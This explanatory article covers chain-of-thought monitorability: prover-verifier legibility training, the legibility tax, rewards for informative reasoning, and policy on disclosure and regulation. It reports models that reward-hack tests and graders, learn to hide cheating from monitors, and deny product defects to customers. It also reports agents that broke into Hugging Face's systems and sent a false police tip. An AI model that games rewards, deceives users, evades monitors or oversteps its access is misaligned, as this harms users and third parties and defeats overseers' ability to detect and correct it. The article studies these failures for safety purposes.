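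The sneaky role makes the verifier less likely to rely on appearances. If a tidy layout is enough to get a solution accepted, the sneaky prover learns to lay out wrong solutions tidily, and the next verifier has to learn a better test.

Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and were correct much more often. The training used no human judgments, so solutions that a small model could check had also become easier for people to check. The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler, and contractors caught fewer of them, although the researchers warn that this pilot study had design flaws.

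The game worked when the verifier's pretraining had used between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's computing power. At 1/10,000, training became unstable and produced weak provers with poor legibility. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check a solution at all, and the same could become true of people as models improve.

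### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give accuracies of about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model.

Whether a checkable model is worth its lower accuracy depends on what the user does with the answers. As an invented example, suppose the checkable model solves 60 of 100 problems correctly and a more accurate model solves 80. The user accepts 90% of the checkable model's correct solutions and 10% of its wrong ones. She can't follow the more accurate model's solutions, so she accepts 70% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. She therefore accepts 54 correct and 4 wrong solutions from the checkable model, and 56 correct and 8 wrong ones from the other.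 The checkable model gives her almost as many correct answers and half as many mistakes. If a computer can check the final answers, she has no reason to accept the lower accuracy.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. They trained a solver only to get the right answer. A translator rewrites the solver's solution in a form the verifier can check, and is rewarded only if it keeps the solver's answer. On a set of grade-school problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%. A single model that they trained with roughly Kirchner and colleagues' method was right 22.3% of the time.

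This suggests that most of the tax came from asking one model to do two jobs. Another possible reason, according to Kim and Lee, is that the single model had no room to reason before writing its proof. They report that translation made the text shorter and better structured, but they didn't test whether people found it easier to check.

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it keeps the solver's answer, and 99.8% of the translations did. But such a translation can still describe a different route to the answer, so it may not accurately explain what the solver computed. That is harmless in a proof, which is valid however its author found it, but it matters a great deal to the bank's applicant, who wants to know why the network refused her. A translator could write her a convincing case for refusing the loan without mentioning her postcode, even if the network had relied on it.

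### Why developers avoid rewarding the reasoning

The same problem arises when developers reward a chain of thought. Rewarding an explanation for looking good tends to make it look better, whether or not it becomes more faithful.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, tested this on three tasks that a model could cheat on:

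- In a programming task, the model saw two of the three tests for its program, so it could write code that passed only those two.
- In a mathematics task, the grader accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer.
- In a translation task, the model had to express a theorem in the language of the proof checker Lean. It earned the reward if the result had no syntax errors, even if it expressed something trivial.

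A second model, the monitor, checked the first model's chain of thought for signs of cheating. When the researchers added a reward for passing this check, the monitor became less accurate on all three tasks. In the programming task, the first model cheated less for about 400 training steps. Then it learned to hide its cheating from the monitor, and the cheating increased again.

Korbak and colleagues warn that rewards for short, valid or inoffensive reasoning could make a chain of thought less faithful. Many safety researchers therefore advise developers to reward only the answer, not the reasoning. A monitor that never influences training can then serve as an independent check.

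Following this advice doesn't guarantee an honest chain of thought. In Anwar and colleagues' mathematics and translation tasks, the reasoning became misleading even when the model earned rewards only for its output. It wrote what looked like a genuine attempt, with correct intermediate steps, then gave an answer that exploited the flaw. The researchers had used hints to encourage cheating on the mathematics task, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

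Korbak and colleagues describe several ways that rewards can indirectly influence a model's reasoning. The same weights produce the chain of thought and the answer, so training the model to give pleasant answers may also make its reasoning more pleasant. Human graders who see the chain of thought may score the answer differently because of it. And if developers use a monitor to find and fix tasks that allow cheating, they may remove only the kinds of cheating that the monitor can detect. Over many training runs, this selects for models whose cheating the monitor can't detect.

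A model can also learn to hide its reasoning from documents it is trained on, even if they never show how. Bakker and Anwar reproduced an experiment in which researchers trained a model on documents describing a monitor and the threat of shutdown if the monitor detected concealment. The documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning, and no reward was based on the chain of thought. Yet when the model acted as a customer-support agent, it denied known product defects in 55.6% of the conversations that involved one, and a monitor caught only 39.5% of these denials.

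The advice has drawbacks too, because developers who never reward reasoning can't correct a bad argument that happens to reach the right answer, or use a reward like DeepSeek's to keep the text in one language. Korbak and colleagues think that supervising the reasoning might improve a model's alignment substantially, so they don't recommend an unconditional ban.

### Using a smaller model that reasons for longer

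Developers can also improve monitorability without changing the reward, by using more computing power. They can replace a large model on low reasoning effort with a smaller model that reasons for longer, like those OpenAI tested in *Monitoring Monitorability*.

The computing power needed to write a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters the model uses. Suppose a model with 200 billion parameters solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, and one with 50 billion needs 6,000. The small model needs a quarter as much computing power per token but writes six times as many tokens, so it uses 50% more computing power in total. In return, the monitor gets a longer record of the reasoning, and the small model probably does less reasoning inside the network without writing it down.

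This only works if the smaller model can match the larger one at all. A developer who wants the best result will run its largest model at high effort, and no smaller model can replace that. A human reader would also have six times as much text to read.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

Anwar and colleagues propose rewarding the chain of thought for how much it reveals about the model's output. They base the reward on conditional mutual information, I(O; Z | X), which is how much the reasoning Z reduces uncertainty about the output O for someone who already knows the prompt X. The reward doesn't depend on whether the text looks honest, and no monitor scores the text.

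To estimate it, they have the model attempt each problem 16 times. They then calculate how likely each output would be after its own reasoning, and how likely it would be on average after the reasoning from all 16 attempts:

Î = log π(o | x, z) − log [ (1/16) Σₖ π(o | x, zₖ) ]

Here π(o | x, z) is the probability that the model gives output o to prompt x after reasoning z, and the sum runs over all the attempts. For example, with four attempts, an output might have a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the others, for an average of 0.3. Then Î is ln(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the reasoning is so vague that the output is equally likely after any of the four, Î is zero.

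The researchers divide Î by the length of the output, so that the model doesn't gain by writing longer answers. They then add it to the reward for the task:

reward = task reward + min(aÎ, b)

where a sets the weight of the new term and b is an upper limit.

They tested this while keeping the reward for passing the monitor's inspection, which had previously taught the model to deceive. With the new term, the monitor stayed accurate. The model stopped cheating on the programming task, never started on the mathematics task and cheated less on the translation task. Another language model marked the chains of thought from 0 to 4 for completeness, using Emmons and colleagues' method:

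| Reward | Programming | Mathematics | Translation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and informativeness | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

Readability was above 3.9 in all nine cases, so a developer who measured only readability would have missed the problem. Completeness was also misleading, because on the mathematics task the reward for passing inspection raised completeness from 2.13 to 3.27 while making the monitor less accurate.

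A more informative chain of thought doesn't always help a monitor. Let Y be the property that the monitor looks for, such as whether the program cheats. Anwar and colleagues proved that an ideal monitor's gain in accuracy from reading the chain of thought is at most √(2 I(Y; Z | X)). If the text carries 0.02 units of information about cheating, reading it can add at most 20 percentage points. But the reward is for information about the whole output, which splits into two parts:

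I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The last term covers all other information in the text about the output. A model could increase it by listing its variable names, which don't help the monitor detect cheating.

The researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, on hard science questions to see whether it would exploit the reward. In some runs, the prompt explained the grading criteria. In one of these runs, the share of chains of thought that stated the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. But a judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of cases, and the average information score rose only modestly. Repeating an answer earns little reward if the other attempts reach the same answer, because their reasoning also makes it likely.

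Training for legibility may reduce accuracy, but the size of the effect is unclear. With an ordinary prompt, the model answered 81.6% of the science questions correctly after training with the new reward, and 91.4% after training on the task alone. When the prompt described the grader in detail, the scores were 90.0% and 89.8%, respectively. Repeated runs would show whether the ten-point gap with the ordinary prompt is real or due to chance.

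### Repairing a damaged chain of thought

In their follow-up, Bakker and Anwar apply the same idea in a separate stage after other training. They concentrate the reward on the least informative chains of thought, because average informativeness could rise while the worst chains stayed useless. They also penalise the model for changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning, which discourages it from giving old words new private meanings.

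They first shortened GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning by rewarding brevity. On science questions, the average length fell from 71 sentences to 24, and the monitorability score, which combines readability and completeness on a 0-to-4 scale, fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The repair restored 56% of the lost score and kept 80% of the token reduction, with an average length of 35 sentences. On competition mathematics, it restored only 24% of the lost score and kept 73% of the token reduction.

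The researchers also repaired a model that had learned to hide its cheating on programming tasks. The repair reduced cheating from 86% of attempts to 27%. It also raised the share of cheating that the monitor caught from 1.4% to 37%, with false alarms on 3.9% of honest programs. Without the penalty for changing the meaning of the reasoning, the monitor caught 55% of the cheating but raised false alarms on 20% of honest programs.

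The same training made chains of thought up to 62% longer in a model whose reasoning had not been shortened. The share containing a passage that measurably affected the answer rose from 41.9% to 45.5%, which could be due to chance. So far, the method looks more useful for repairing damaged chains of thought than for improving undamaged ones. Bakker and Anwar caution that they caused the damage on purpose, and that nobody has shown whether the repair works on problems that arise naturally in stronger agents.

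### Who pays and who benefits

The developer pays for the extra tokens and accepts the lower accuracy, but much of the benefit goes to other people. Delaney, Guest and Araujo (2025), in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, expect monitoring to become more important for public safety and national security as companies and governments use AI for higher-stakes work. Outsiders can be harmed, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face's systems in 2026. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI said its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the agents if it had been running.

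Developers might all neglect monitorability even if they all value it. Suppose each of three developers can protect monitorability by giving up 3 units of value, and that doing so brings all three a benefit of 2 units each. If all of them protect it, each gains 6 and gives up 3, for a net gain of 3. A developer that stops while the other two continue gains 4 and gives up nothing, so it is better off stopping. If all three stop for this reason, they all end up with zero.

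Davies and Bearman hope that regular disclosure would assure each developer that its competitors are also keeping their models monitorable. In the example, this assurance isn't enough, because a developer does best by stopping even when it knows the others will continue. Disclosure would have to make a developer that stopped lose more than 1 unit, for instance through lost customers. The release of GPT-6 Astra suggests that the damage to a company's reputation can be too small to deter it. OpenAI reported a substantial fall in monitorability, faced heavy criticism and released the model anyway.

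### What developers have agreed to

In a 2025 paper, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results with each model and consider them when making decisions about training and release. For example, a developer whose model became harder to monitor during training might release an earlier version. The requests aren't binding, and the researchers wrote as individuals. They also considered asking companies to show users chains of thought, but made no recommendation because this might pressure companies to make the text look safe.

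Developers have mostly followed the advice on publishing. Davies and Bearman audited disclosures up to October 2026 and found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all fully report how much the chain of thought helps a monitor. All three report only partly on readability, faithfulness, how much harmful behaviour escapes detection, and outside access to chains of thought and details of the architecture. The companies use different tests, so their figures are hard to compare.

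Developers attach conditions to their promises of access. Google DeepMind says it may let outsiders see raw chains of thought if this is proportionate to a specific purpose. Anthropic says it would generally seek to tell outside evaluators about a model's architecture when this is highly relevant to risk, but it worries about leaks. In practice, some developers have gone further and shared internal models and their raw chains of thought with the nonprofit evaluator METR.

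The Frontier Model Forum also recommends standards for measuring monitorability and using it as a key metric in release decisions. None of this is a commitment to withhold a model that falls below a set level of monitorability. Constantin (2026) writes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki, a co-author of the 2025 paper, has warned against a race into unmonitorability.

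### Proposals for a shared limit

Several researchers want an agreed way to tell when a model does too much unwritten reasoning. In September 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, called for companies to publish externally verified information about how much unwritten reasoning their architectures allow. It suggests measuring what Google DeepMind calls opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without producing an intermediate step that people can interpret. Redwood has also published a specific version of the measure.

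Serial depth depends on a network's design, so an inspector could calculate it without trusting the developer's tests, and a model couldn't lower it by behaving well during an evaluation. A limit on depth would slow the move to looped networks. But ordinary training can still teach a network to do more in each step, so unwritten reasoning could increase even under the limit.

Neuralese is reasoning in a network's internal numbers instead of words. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* proposes that companies limit it by agreeing on conditions for using models internally, based on tests of how well people can audit and monitor them. Developers who believe that neuralese or rewards on reasoning do no harm could use either if they could show this in the tests. This approach allows better methods, but it depends on tests that a capable model may recognise. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan,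 two of Korbak's co-authors at Google DeepMind, likewise want developers to show that any move away from written reasoning doesn't make models harder to monitor. According to Davies and Bearman, they also suggest that regulation might be needed to preserve transparent architectures.

A shared limit would change the calculation in the three-developer example only if breaking it had consequences. A government could fine developers that break it, or buy only models that meet a minimum standard. Either way, the government would need a test it trusts, and developers currently run most of the tests themselves.

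### The legal case for monitorable AI

*Suspicious Minds*, a 2026 article by Winter and Cullen O'Keefe in the legal publication Lawfare, argues that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability. It describes the year's incidents in criminal-law terms, calling the attack on Hugging Face a conspiracy. In another incident, Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department. Winter and O'Keefe conclude that developers should not make AI more capable if doing so makes it harder for people to scrutinise.

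Courts often need to know why someone acted as well as what they did. An AI agent that sends a false tip might have made a mistake, followed bad instructions or deliberately deceived someone, and a court could assign responsibility differently in each case. The agent's chain of thought may be the best available record of what led to the act. If the agent didn't write out its reasoning, investigators would have only its actions and instructions. Even a readable chain of thought is weak evidence if it doesn't reflect the agent's actual reasoning, so a court would need some way to test it.

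### What the law requires

Some existing laws require explanations of individual decisions, while newer ones mainly require developers to publish information about their models:

- US lenders have had to give specific reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The official interpretation of the rules says that these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored.
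- Since May 2018, the EU's data protection law has entitled people to meaningful information about the logic behind certain fully automated decisions that significantly affect them.
- Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them. A voluntary code of practice helps companies comply. Constantin reports that it turns the reporting Korbak and colleagues recommended into a filing to the EU's AI Office.
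- Since January 2026, California has required large developers of frontier models to publish their safety frameworks. A similar law in New York takes effect in January 2027.
- From December 2027, the AI Act will require many high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their outputs. For AI in some regulated products, this duty starts in August 2028.

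The US credit rule comes closest to requiring a faithful explanation. If the bank operated in the US, it would break the rule by telling the applicant that her debts were the reason when its network had relied on her postcode, however plausible the explanation sounded. The frontier laws require developers to disclose how they manage risks, but set no minimum for how readable or faithful a model's reasoning must be.
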